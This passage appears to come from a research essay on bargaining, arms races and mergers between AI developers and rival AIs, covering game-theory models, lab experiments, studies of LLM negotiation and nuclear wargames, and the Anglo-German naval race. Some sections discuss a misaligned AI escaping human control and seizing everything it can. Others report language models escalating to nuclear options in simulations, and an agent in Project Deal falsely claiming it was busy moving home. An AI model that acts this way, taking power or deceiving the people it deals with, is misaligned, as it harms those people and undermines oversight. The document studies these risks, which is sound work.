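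Developers might make their systems compatible by agreeing on how to train AIs to negotiate, giving the people who rate the AIs' behaviour the same instructions, or adopting a common procedure for high-stakes disputes. Torges expects such agreements to be largely self-enforcing, since a developer that abandoned the common approach would make conflict more likely and harm itself. They would also avoid the expense of running a joint organisation. Torges knows of no case in which organisations merged or built a single system simply to solve a coordination problem, which is usually solved with standards. Governments have pooled money and skills for joint projects such as the particle physics laboratory CERN, but for other reasons.

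Compatible systems do not stop a race for leverage. Two AIs that follow the same bargaining rule will avoid a breakdown, but if the rule rewards strength, each developer still gains by having more compute when the talks begin. The agreement is self-enforcing only while neither side can do better by force, and Powell's condition implies that this may not last. Torges argues that a joint system, by contrast, would address the race, remove bargaining between the AIs, and be harder for a partner to abandon. Developers would in effect carry out the merger themselves, and could negotiate its goals while all of them were still uncertain about the outcome. They would also have to settle their disagreements about what the system should do, and a single alignment failure would affect all of them. Torges thinks a joint system is most likely if there are only a few private developers and they take the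 stakes seriously, and is more pessimistic about rival national projects.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made a public commitment along these lines in its 2018 Charter. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI said it was concerned that the final stage of development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions.

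Unlike the early deal in Forethought's model, the clause guarantees OpenAI no share. A developer that assists the leader gives up its leverage and relies on the leader's values. That makes sense if the two want nearly the same future, since it then matters little who wins. Assisting a rival with very different goals would be reckless, and the clause excludes such rivals by requiring the project to be value-aligned. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and a company in close competition has a strong incentive to judge its rivals' values or precautions inadequate.

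It is unclear whether the clause still applies. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, does not include it. The document says OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is a much weaker commitment than helping a competitor finish first. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported the omission as the end of the promise to step aside.

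However, the old Charter, including the full clause, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. An agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), made when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, requires the company to publish the Charter. The watchdog group Not For Private Gain (2026) reads the restructuring agreements as requiring OpenAI to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. In September 2026 the group called on OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the commitment and explain how it was preparing to fulfill it.

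OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. It also argues that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop competing when a rival gets close. That promise has no agreed procedure, no outside judge of when it applies and no stated penalty for ignoring it, so a rival deciding how fast to build would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help.

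## When one side can hold back without an agreement

A developer that cannot rely on its rivals' promises can still hold back on its own. In the arming model, a side ended up with 80 if both held back, 50 if both raced fully, and about 43 if it held back alone. Whether restraint is worth that risk depends largely on why the rival is building.

### Fear and ambition

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how states that want only to keep what they have can end up arming against each other. In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make its neighbours less safe, and they respond by arming too. A rival that builds out of fear will slow down if the threat recedes, while one that wants to expand will build anyway.

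Suppose a fearful rival copies whatever the human-aligned side does, and an ambitious one always races. If the human-aligned side races, it gets 50 against either rival. If it holds back, it gets 80 against a fearful rival and 43 against an ambitious one, so restraint is better on average if the chance that the rival is fearful is above about 18 percent. If restraint got it nothing against an ambitious rival, that chance would have to exceed 62.5 percent.

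Jervis considers this harm from being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated has time to see what others do before it arms. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the Continent from across the sea, while Austria, with powerful neighbours on all sides, felt it had to intervene early.

Planners can also overlook restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo recommended building, based on what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did, but it left out the case where neither did.

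Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. British leaders assumed that Hitler had limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Jervis judges that their policy would have suited a contented Germany, but it helped destroy Europe when applied to the Germany they faced.

The human-aligned side therefore needs a way to tell which kind of rival it faces and to show which kind it is. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a numerical version. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. A hostile player gets 2 if it exploits the other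 and 1 if both cooperate, and its other payoffs are the same. They play two rounds, with different stakes in each.

Suppose each player thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is benign. With these payoffs, cooperation in the first round identifies a benign player if the first round's stakes are between 40 and 67 percent of the second's. At lower stakes, hostile players also cooperate at first so that they can exploit the other player later, and at higher stakes, benign players won't take the risk. If the chance is only 10 percent, the range shrinks to 20 to 25 percent. Some suitable level always exists in theory, but it is easier to miss when the players trust each other less.

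In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test, benign players identified each other best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicted. But cooperation between them failed much more often than the model implies, and low initial trust did more harm than predicted. A developer could apply the idea by first delaying something it could do without, such as one training run, and seeing whether its rival does the same.

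### Enough strength instead of equal strength

How much a restrained side can safely lose depends partly on what happens when talks fail. The share formula assumes that failed talks lead to war. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1996), two sides instead exchange offers, and either can stop at any time and try to impose a settlement by force, at some loss to itself. If neither side expects to get more by force than from the bargain they would reach without that option, the option doesn't change the terms.

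Suppose the ordinary bargain gives each side half, a war would destroy 20 percent of everything, and the rival has linear values. A rival with a 60 percent chance of winning can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the total from war, so it accepts half. It would demand more only if its chance rose above 62.5 percent. The human-aligned side can therefore keep its half with a 37.5 percent chance of winning, whereas the share formula would give it only 40 percent of the total at those odds. In general, to keep its share, the human-aligned side needs a chance of winning of at least 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − c), where s is its share in the ordinary bargain and c is the fraction a war would destroy.

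| Human share in the ordinary bargain | War destroys 2% | War destroys 20% | War destroys 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 49% | 37.5% | 0% |
| One quarter | 23% | 6% | 0% |

If war would be destructive, a side that would be content with a quarter of the resources needs very little strength. A side with logarithmic values might be content with that share.

The ordinary bargain is the weak point. Powell finds that talks are least likely to break down when the balance of power matches the existing division of benefits. Nobody yet owns the resources of the distant future, so there may be no existing division to fall back on. Also, if a rival expects to win quickly and with little loss, the table's first column applies, and the human-aligned side needs near parity to keep half.

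Whether one side can hold back also depends on the kind of strength it has. Jervis argues that when defence is much easier than attack, a state can be safe with forces far smaller than its rival's, and its defences alarm nobody. Around 1960, some American analysts thought that both superpowers would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. AI developers could similarly protect their models from theft and spread their computers over many sites. But compute can be used for attack as well as defence, since a developer can use the same chips to look for flaws in its own software or in its rival's.

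### Restraint that nobody can see

Restraint won't reassure a fearful rival that can't observe it. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a claimant that takes some amount of a disputed resource and a responder that sees only an imperfect signal of how much. The responder then accepts the claim or starts a costly conflict. For example, a state might see a new installation on a contested island without knowing whether it is civilian or military. Both sides know each other's preferences, so the model doesn't involve hidden intentions.

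In every equilibrium where the responder sometimes accepts, the claimant takes the whole resource and the responder sometimes fights. If the responder expected the claimant to take less, it would accept whatever signal it saw, because fighting would gain it nothing. The claimant could then take more without a fight. When the errors in the signal follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the resource, conflict still occurs about 4.5 percent of the time in the equilibrium with the least conflict. When the standard deviation is 50 percent, conflict occurs 30 percent of the time in that equilibrium.

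If the two sides meet repeatedly and both see the same signal, the responder can deter large claims. It does so by fighting whenever the signal crosses a set threshold, even though it expects the claim to be moderate. When only the responder sees the signal, Wolitzky shows that a large class of strategies cannot deter the claimant from taking everything. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) draw a similar contrast in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, where public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation and private ones lead to conflict.

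This gives a developer that holds back a reason to let inspectors publish their findings, so that rivals don't have to depend on secret intelligence. Jervis adds that inspection gives early warning if a rival changes course, although it cannot guarantee that the rival's intentions will stay benign. Inspectors could also miss a better algorithm, so a developer that has stopped buying hardware may still look dangerous.

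The rival may also prefer not to observe the developer's restraint closely. Wolitzky finds that when both sides make claims, each does better if it sees the other's claims poorly while the other sees its claims clearly. A developer cannot easily hold a rival to a matching concession if the rival pays little attention to the developer's restraint.

### Leverage sends the wrong message

Even when a rival can see everything, a developer that wants both leverage and trust has to send conflicting messages. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) distinguishes coercive bargaining, in which a state wants its opponent to believe that their goals conflict and that it will fight for its share, from reassurance, in which it wants the opponent to believe that their goals are compatible. Building a large new computing cluster makes the first message more believable and the second less so.

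Yoder argues that reassurance is the harder of the two, for three reasons. The first is that a rising power has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it intends to do later, so its good behaviour proves little. American observers had this difficulty with China in the early 2000s. A rising power's threats are easier to believe, because it will be better able to carry them out as it grows.

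The second reason is that disarming to show goodwill makes a state more vulnerable to everyone, whereas a state that builds weapons to show resolve can use them if a fight comes. Honest states therefore hesitate to send the signals that would distinguish them from dishonest ones. Similarly, a developer that delays a model to reassure one rival loses ground to all the others.

The third is ambiguity about motives. In bargaining, a state gains by admitting what it cares about most, because it wants concessions there. But a state with hostile aims trying to seem friendly will blame its behaviour on something its opponent cares little about. Similarly, a developer seeking dominance would describe its data centres as a response to customer demand, and an honest developer would give the same explanation.

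The two messages are still compatible. Yoder cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a threat to shoot works only if those who comply are assured they won't be shot. A developer could keep enough strength to resist an attack while visibly giving up the means to launch one. But reassurance is possible only if the rival is unsure about the developer's goals and those goals don't conflict too badly with the rival's. A government that has already decided a foreign laboratory is an enemy will treat the laboratory's restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

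### Rules that do not pay for threats

Each side would also have less reason to build up resources if the bargaining rule did not reward threats. John Nash's original solution takes the disagreement point as given. In 1953 he extended it to what is now called the variable-threat game, in which each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and those commitments set the disagreement point for the bargaining that follows.

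Suppose a rival AI can follow its own plan, worth 40 to it and 20 to humans, or a joint plan worth 30 to it and 70 to humans, and the two sides can pay each other. If the rival threatens to follow its own plan, agreeing on the joint plan raises the total from 60 to 100. Each side gets half of the gain, so the rival ends up with 60 and humans with 40. Now suppose the rival builds a weapon that can destroy 20 of what humans have, without losing anything itself. Carrying out its threat would now leave humans with nothing, so the split shifts to 70 for the rival and 30 for humans, even though the weapon produces nothing and is never fired.

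The ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, is a rule from online discussions of how rational agents should bargain. In this example, it starts from the 40 that the rival would get by simply pursuing its own interests. Humans give the rival 10 to choose the joint plan, plus a token amount to make the deal worthwhile, and keep about 60. The weapon doesn't affect the result, because the rival would gain nothing by firing it. When both sides have real choices to make, the rule averages the results of each side moving first against an opponent that only pursues its own interests.

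A theorem shows that weapons of this kind never affect the ROSE value, for any number of parties that can pay one another. It covers weapons that cost nothing to use, can accompany any other action, and simply subtract from what the victim would otherwise have. In the simple case where one side acts and the other can only pay, five conditions lead to this rule and no other:

- no party gets less than it could guarantee itself;
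- the deal wastes nothing;
- duplicate options make no difference;
- extra options never hurt the side that acts;
- free weapons change nothing.

The rule's inventor concedes that it is weaker against conditional threats, which harm the victim only if it refuses to give in. Suppose humans can keep their AI running, for payoffs of 60 to them and 40 to the rival, or shut it down, for payoffs of 20 and 70. The ROSE value is 60 for humans and 40 for the rival. If the rival sets up a weapon to destroy everything unless humans shut down their AI, it can claim 70 when it moves first. It still gets 40 when humans move first, so its average rises to 55 and humans fall to 45. The rival therefore gains from the threat, although, in an improvement on Nash's rule, a more destructive weapon would gain it nothing further.

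The rule also rewards real gains in resources. In the first example, if more compute raised the rival's own plan from 40 to 50 and left the joint plan unchanged, the rival would get 50 and humans would fall from 60 to 50. If the same compute added 10 to the rival's payoff from both plans, the rival would still get 50, but humans would keep 60. The rule would also give 55 to a rival that could gain 55 by actually conquering humans. So the rule removes the reward for extortion, but a developer that passes up productive compute may still lose part of its share.

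Both sides would have to accept the rule, and it is not always obvious who is making the threat. In the game of Chicken, two drivers drive straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who never gives in to threats may see the other's refusal to swerve as a threat, and if both think this way, they crash.

### Cooperation between companies

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), considers when competing developers would choose to cooperate. A company should cooperate if its expected payoff from cooperating is greater than its expected payoff from not cooperating, or p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d. In this formula only, p is the chance that the other company cooperates, a is the payoff if both cooperate, b is the payoff from cooperating when the other company doesn't, c is the payoff from not cooperating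 when the other company does, and d is the payoff if neither cooperates.

The arming model's figures are 80, 43, 94 and 50 in that order. With these numbers, racing is better whatever the value of p. This differs from the 18 percent threshold above because the 94 assumes a rival that doesn't respond, whereas a fearful rival would soon match the build-up and reduce the 94 to 50. Askell and colleagues accept that cooperation is easier when companies interact repeatedly, but warn that very rapid AI progress would make development more like a single round, leaving little time for a rival's response to matter.

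Cooperation here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while continuing to compete. This is less demanding than giving up compute, and a company loses less leverage by doing it. Customers, regulators and courts can also make cooperation profitable by rewarding companies for safe products and penalizing them for carelessly made ones.

Askell and colleagues think cooperation is harder when the leading companies are close together, because each gains more by cutting corners when the others don't. This complicates the advice to stay close to the leader to avoid missing out on a deal, because a close follower makes it harder for everyone to keep holding back.

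### A rival that reassurance cannot reach

Customers and courts can do little to restrain a misaligned AI that has escaped human control, and reassurance may not restrain it at all. In Kydd's model, a hostile player exploits an opponent it is sure will cooperate. A paperclip maximiser would rather spend its resources on paperclips than on weapons, so it might build fewer weapons if it believed it was safe, but it would still take everything if it could do so easily. Yoder's argument about rising powers applies to any agent that expects to become stronger, so friendly behaviour would be poor evidence of the AI's goals.

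Until such an AI acts for itself, though, the rival is the company or government building it. Restraint is most likely to slow the rival during this period, because the people in charge can be afraid and the human-aligned side can reassure them.

After that, restraint has to be worthwhile even if the rival never responds. The arming model gives 43 for restraint and 50 for racing. If the chance of alignment without haste is 80 percent, restraint is still better for humans when racing would lower that chance below about 69 percent. But if restraint would leave humans with nothing, no amount of extra care can make up for it, and the human-aligned side has to build at least enough strength to make conquest unprofitable for the rival.

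## Experiments with people and with AI agents

In the models so far, rivals calculate correctly. Experimenters have watched people and AI systems make similar choices, and their results bear on three claims: stronger parties get better terms, rivals match each other's build-ups, and rivals arm less when they have a chance to settle. The stakes were small, with students taking home an average of about 22 US dollars in one of the main studies and about 24 in another. No player, human or AI, could merge with a rival.

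### How much people spend on fighting

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the paradox of power on 279 people in 24 experiments. Each pair played the arming model, dividing their resources between production and fighting. In some versions, each player's share of the output was proportional to their fighting effort. In others, it was proportional to the fourth power of that effort, so a player who put in twice as much as a rival took 94 percent of the output. For two players with 100 each, the fourth-power rule raises predicted spending on fighting from 50 to 80 each.

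*Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, Abbink's survey of the field, reports that these players spent less on fighting than theory predicts, though they came much closer to the prediction than to full cooperation. They fought harder when fighting was more decisive. Poorer players gained on richer ones in exactly the conditions where theory said they would. The poorest should sometimes have put everything into fighting and generally didn't, but the only possible mistake in those cases was to spend too little, which lowers the average. The experiment therefore supports the warning that extra resources may do little for the richer side unless conflict is decisive.

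Players who kept the same partner cooperated more than those who changed partners. Behaviour was further from the selfish prediction in the sixteenth round than overall. When one player in a pair held back, the other tended to hold back too. Durham and colleagues interpret this as people learning to cooperate.

In contests for a fixed prize, people typically spend 50 to 200 percent more than theory predicts. *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013) reports an experiment with 104 students in which two players competed for a prize worth 60 points, and each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the pair's spending. Theory predicts that each player would spend 15 points. Players who could not negotiate spent 29.3 on average, so a typical pair spent 58.6 points competing for 60.

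In the paradox-of-power games, effort that goes into fighting shrinks the total that the players share, whereas a contest prize stays the same size however much they spend. Neither study tests whether this difference explains the gap. If it does, AI developers may be prone to overspending, because what they spend on chips this year doesn't noticeably shrink the resources of the distant future.

Developers are also organisations, which may compete harder than individuals do. In *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, groups spent substantially more than individuals, although in theory group size should make no difference. Towards the end, groups' losses were 257 percent of the predicted amount. When members could punish one another after seeing each other's contributions, losses reached 869 percent. These results cast doubt on Garfinkel and Skaperdas's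 theoretical finding that groups make conflict less severe, at least for contests over a fixed prize.

### Arms races driven by fear

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2021) removed the prize. They paired 228 students, who earned money from lotteries over 12 rounds. In each round, a player could buy one rocket for one Australian dollar. A player with more rockets could pay AU$1.50 to strike, which wiped out everything the victim had earned and 90 percent of their later earnings. If the two had equal numbers of rockets, a strike destroyed both players.

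An attacker gained nothing except safety. Players who cared only about money and expected the same of their partners should never have bought a rocket or launched a strike.

| Condition | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 13 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
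| Half-rocket head start, with trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

When players started out equal and could see each other's rockets, both players bought a rocket in every round in 12 of the 29 pairs. In the other 17, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. The experimenters asked buyers in the two equal-start conditions why they bought rockets, and 82 percent said they wanted insurance against attack, while fewer than 5 percent said they wanted to attack. People may describe their motives too favorably afterward, but the pattern is close to Jervis's security dilemma.

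The head start of half a rocket was enough to make most pairs violent. Nine of the favoured players struck in the first round. In four other pairs, the favoured player neither struck nor bought a rocket in that round, and the weaker player overtook them and eventually struck. These four pairs suggest that holding back while slightly ahead is risky.

Larger gaps between players were safer. Fifteen of the 21 strikes came when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. Players also matched each other less often when one side began ahead. Among pairs that stayed peaceful, players spent an average of AU$3.17 when one side began ahead, compared with AU$10.38 when they started level and could see each other's rockets. Some of that difference may reflect which pairs stayed peaceful. Still, a human-aligned side could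 take it as evidence that a large lead discourages rivals from keeping up. But to build such a lead from parity, it would have to pass through the narrow leads at which most of the strikes occurred.

Hiding the rockets prevented most strikes but did not reduce spending. In 16 of the hidden pairs one player was ahead at some point, and none of those pairs ended in a strike. This complicates the case for letting inspectors publish what a restrained developer has built, because a rival can also learn from the publication that it is ahead. In this game, a player who could see that they were ahead could strike without risk.

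Visible defences are less dangerous. Abbink describes a 2001 experiment by Carter and Anderton in which one player produced goods and fortified them, and the other saw the fortifications before deciding how much to spend on attacking. Attackers chose their most profitable reply 86.3 percent of the time. In theory, attackers should spend nothing when attacks are ineffective enough, and the results strongly supported this. So people do respond to a rival's build-up, and may spend less if it makes attack unprofitable.

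### What strength and skill are worth in a negotiation

Abbink and colleagues also tested whether arms improve a player's terms. In the trade condition, players bargained in each round over how to split AU$7, and if they failed to agree, each kept only their lottery winnings. In the pairs that stayed peaceful, 89.3 percent of the bargains were even splits. Each extra rocket was associated with a demand only about three cents higher, and the statistical evidence for this was marginal. At that rate, a rocket bought for a dollar in the first round would have brought in less than 40 cents over the rest of the game.

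The threat behind those rockets was weak, because a strike ended all further trade and won the attacker nothing. Strength mattered more in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015), where players of unequal fighting strength bargained to avoid a fight. Their agreements reflected that inequality, but when players made their own demands, greater inequality made conflict more likely. When the experimenters supplied a mediator's proposal instead, inequality did not affect how often players fought. Leverage can thus improve a party's terms but also make agreement less likely.

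AI agents add another possible source of leverage, since a more capable system may negotiate better. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine language models haggle over cars, electronics and real estate. The seller knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, played both roles, the average discount from the retail price was 6.1 percent. When it bought from the much weaker GPT-3.5, the discount rose to 17.4 percent, and the seller received 14 percent less. Two small Qwen models, as sellers, received about 7 to 8 percent less.

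Weaker buyers lost only 1 to 2 percent by comparison. The money figures come from just 39 successful negotiations, with an average price of about 1.4 million dollars, so real estate dominates them. In a separate test of six Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models got better prices both as buyers and as sellers.

The stronger models sometimes lost sales by bargaining hard. OpenAI's o3 was the toughest negotiator overall, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. More resources could even weaken an agent's position. Buyers tended to accept any price within their budget, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the most generous budget than at the budget where they bargained hardest.

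In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, let AI agents buy and sell real possessions for them in four parallel versions of an office marketplace. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, differences of about 13 and 12 percent of the mean price of $20.05. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person.

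Some employees had asked their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no statistically significant effect once the analysis allowed for their higher asking prices. The employees barely noticed the difference between the models. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the fairest score, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on average. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. If people cannot tell that they got a bad price for a bicycle, they may find it much harder to tell that their AI has accepted a poor share in a merger.

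The worst threat these agents could make was to walk away, so the experiments measure negotiating skill, which the share formula leaves out, rather than the value of being able to win a war. They show that capability can also affect the terms of a deal through negotiating skill. A developer could improve its agent's negotiating without acquiring more compute, which might frighten rivals less.

### Offers before the fight

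In the fixed-prize contest, people wasted nearly the whole prize when they could not negotiate. Kimbrough and Sheremeta then let one player, the proposer, offer the other, the responder, a payment before either had spent anything. A responder who accepted gave up all claim to the prize in the binding version, but could take the money and still compete for it in the non-binding version.

A responder could expect to gain 15 points from fighting. Theory therefore predicts that if the deal is binding, the proposer will offer 15, keep 45 and avoid a fight. If the deal is not binding, the proposer should offer nothing, because the responder will fight whatever the offer.

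| | No offers | Binding offers | Non-binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted joint gain | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Actual joint gain | 1.4 | 42.8 | 18.7 |
| Pairs that avoided a fight | none | 68% | 14% |
| Spending per player in a fight | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |

Binding offers cut a pair's average spending from 58.6 points to about 17, the clearest experimental support for the claim that a chance to settle reduces arming. Non-binding offers cut it to about 41, although theory predicted they would have no effect. Most of that reduction came from pairs that still fought but spent less. Proposers who made larger offers tended to spend less, perhaps because an offer signalled a wish to cooperate. Unenforceable promises between AI developers could likewise have some effect without stopping a race.

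The binding deal is the closest any of these experiments came to a merger, but the laboratory's software enforced it perfectly. Kimbrough and Sheremeta also caution that the results could change if players armed before negotiating, as AI developers seem likely to do. *The Costs of Conflict* offers some hope even then. Its participants chose their arms and then decided whether to cooperate, over repeated rounds. They cooperated nearly a third more when the damage from conflict grew with their arsenals than when it did not.

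Repeated play also reduced fighting considerably in *On the Escalation and De-Escalation of Conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2014), because some groups stopped altogether. Many of these groups stopped only after substantial initial conflict, and the players first had to send costly signals.

Another way to reduce fighting is to take the decision away from the players. In a 2005 experiment by Duffy and Kim, which Abbink describes, people chose to be producers or predators, and in one condition a government player set how much every producer spent on defence. Groups with a government moved faster towards the predicted outcome of just enough defence to deter all predators. In one session without a government, everyone sometimes became a predator and nobody produced anything. The study is weak evidence because it had only three sessions per condition, but its results agree with the models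 in which a common rule does better than separate choices.

Ideas of fairness limited how far people could exploit a strong position. Proposers in the binding version of the contest offered 26.2 points on average instead of 15, and responders still rejected about a third of the offers. The average rejected offer was 23.3 points, while a responder who refused could expect to gain only about 3.5 by fighting. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some people enjoy winning for its own sake, and that others resent unequal terms or the proposer's unearned advantage.

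AI agents can fail to agree even without resentment. Stastny and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, trained agents on games with several efficient outcomes, similar to the game Bach or Stravinsky. Learning methods that usually produce cooperation failed to do so when the agents had learned different ideas of a fair result. Agents that could switch between norms cooperated more often, but some failures remained because an agent that accommodates every partner is easy to exploit.

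Language models in later experiments also sometimes failed to agree, but for simpler reasons. In Zhu and colleagues' study, some weaker buyers kept asking for discounts until they ran out of rounds, even after the seller had named a final price. *Project Deal* went more smoothly, but all of its agents were Claude models, which may have shared a sense of what is fair. Systems from rival developers could differ much more.

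### Language models in simulated crises

Language models have been less willing to back down in simulated crises than in marketplaces. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

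No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew. Under pressure, the models at most reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides' signals were credible. Full-scale nuclear attacks happened, but rarely. The scoring may have encouraged some of this behavior, since the side with the higher standing at the end won if neither side had won outright.

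Deadlines sharply changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 seemed passive in games without a deadline and lost all of them. In games with one, it won 75 percent and was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. Each model played just 12 games against the other two, so the percentages are rough. Still, GPT-5.2's reversal is a reason to doubt that an AI's restraint in calm conditions will last if it comes to believe a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

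The behavior in earlier wargames was closer to mirroring. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rivera and colleagues found most models escalated in conflicts between invented countries. Some fell into arms races, which in rare cases led to the deployment of nuclear weapons. The escalation followed no reliable pattern.

Jensen and colleagues put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58 percent, but also the most likely to choose nuclear use, at 1.9 percent. Averages can hide a small chance of an extreme choice, which matters a great deal when one such choice could destroy everything.

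The answers were also unstable. When the experimenters asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. A model that reacts this way may be imitating a country's expected behavior rather than expressing any goal of its own.

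Role-playing appeared in the marketplace too. One agent in *Project Deal* said it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new home, and Anthropic suspects that the model was acting as a human would online. Models in a simulated nuclear crisis may draw on the many books and films about the Cold War. They have nothing to lose if the imaginary world ends, so their aggression is weak evidence about an AI that controls real resources and wants to keep them.

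Language models have less of a character to play in abstract games. Payne reports on an earlier study with Alloui-Cros (2025) that covered nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected, while Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. OpenAI's models kept cooperating at a high rate whoever they faced, and their results were catastrophic in groups full of hostile opponents.

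## Historical build-ups meant to win better terms

Governments have made similar choices with real fleets and missiles, sometimes with the stated aim of getting better terms from a rival. The results range from complete failure to a treaty that gave one side more than it had expected.

### Tirpitz's fleet

From 1898, Germany built a battle fleet to get better treatment from Britain. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, did not expect to outbuild the Royal Navy. According to Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, he wanted two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three of Britain's. This ratio was meant to make war so risky for Britain that it would accept Germany as an equal among global empires.

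The plan worked only if Britain did not match Germany's build-up. In the memo *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), Germany's Imperial Naval Office calculated that the existing naval law gave Germany a battle fleet one-third as strong as Britain's, and that an amendment would raise this to two-thirds. The office expected the objection that Britain would build too, but argued that Britain had so many old ships to replace, and such trouble finding crews, that its fleet could not grow as fast.

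For several years British planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany. Then Britain settled its main disputes with both, Japan destroyed Russia's sea power, and the German Navy Bill of 1908 made Germany the obvious rival. Between 1908 and 1912 Britain launched 29 capital ships and Germany 17, according to Maurer (2014). Germany's naval budget almost doubled, while Britain's rose by just over 40 percent. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 modern capital ships in service or under construction, and Germany had 26, or 58 percent of the British total.

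Winston Churchill, who took charge of the Royal Navy in 1911, threatened to build two ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. Further German building would then have weakened Germany relative to Britain. If Germany had added three ships to the 1914 totals and Britain six, the German fleet would have fallen to 57 percent of the British one. Churchill also offered a "naval holiday" in which Britain would skip five ships if Germany skipped the three it planned for 1913. He made similar offers twice more in 1913, and Germany refused them all.

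The fleet did help bring Britain to negotiate. The historian Röhl reports that when Britain agreed to talks in Berlin in 1912, Kaiser Wilhelm II saw this as confirmation that fear of his fleet had worked. But the German government wanted Britain to promise neutrality in return for naval concessions. *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War* recounts that Britain refused, even after the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, offered to make the promise depend on who was the aggressor.

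Maurer finds that Bethmann Hollweg saw battleships as bargaining chips, weapons that a state builds or plans partly to trade away. Tirpitz did not, and the Kaiser sided with him. Tirpitz also feared that a pause in building would strengthen his opponents in parliament, and German shipyards depended on the orders. Whatever its original purpose, a build-up can create people who will oppose ending it.

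Tirpitz (1920) defended his record in *England and the German Fleet*, arguing that Britain grew more respectful as the German fleet grew and citing an Anglo-German treaty that was ready to sign in 1914. But by then Britain had secured its naval lead, which could equally explain the improved relations. Many historians of the Royal Navy now think the German challenge mattered less to British policy than older accounts suggest. If they are right, the fleet gave Germany less leverage than Tirpitz believed.

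### The Washington ratio

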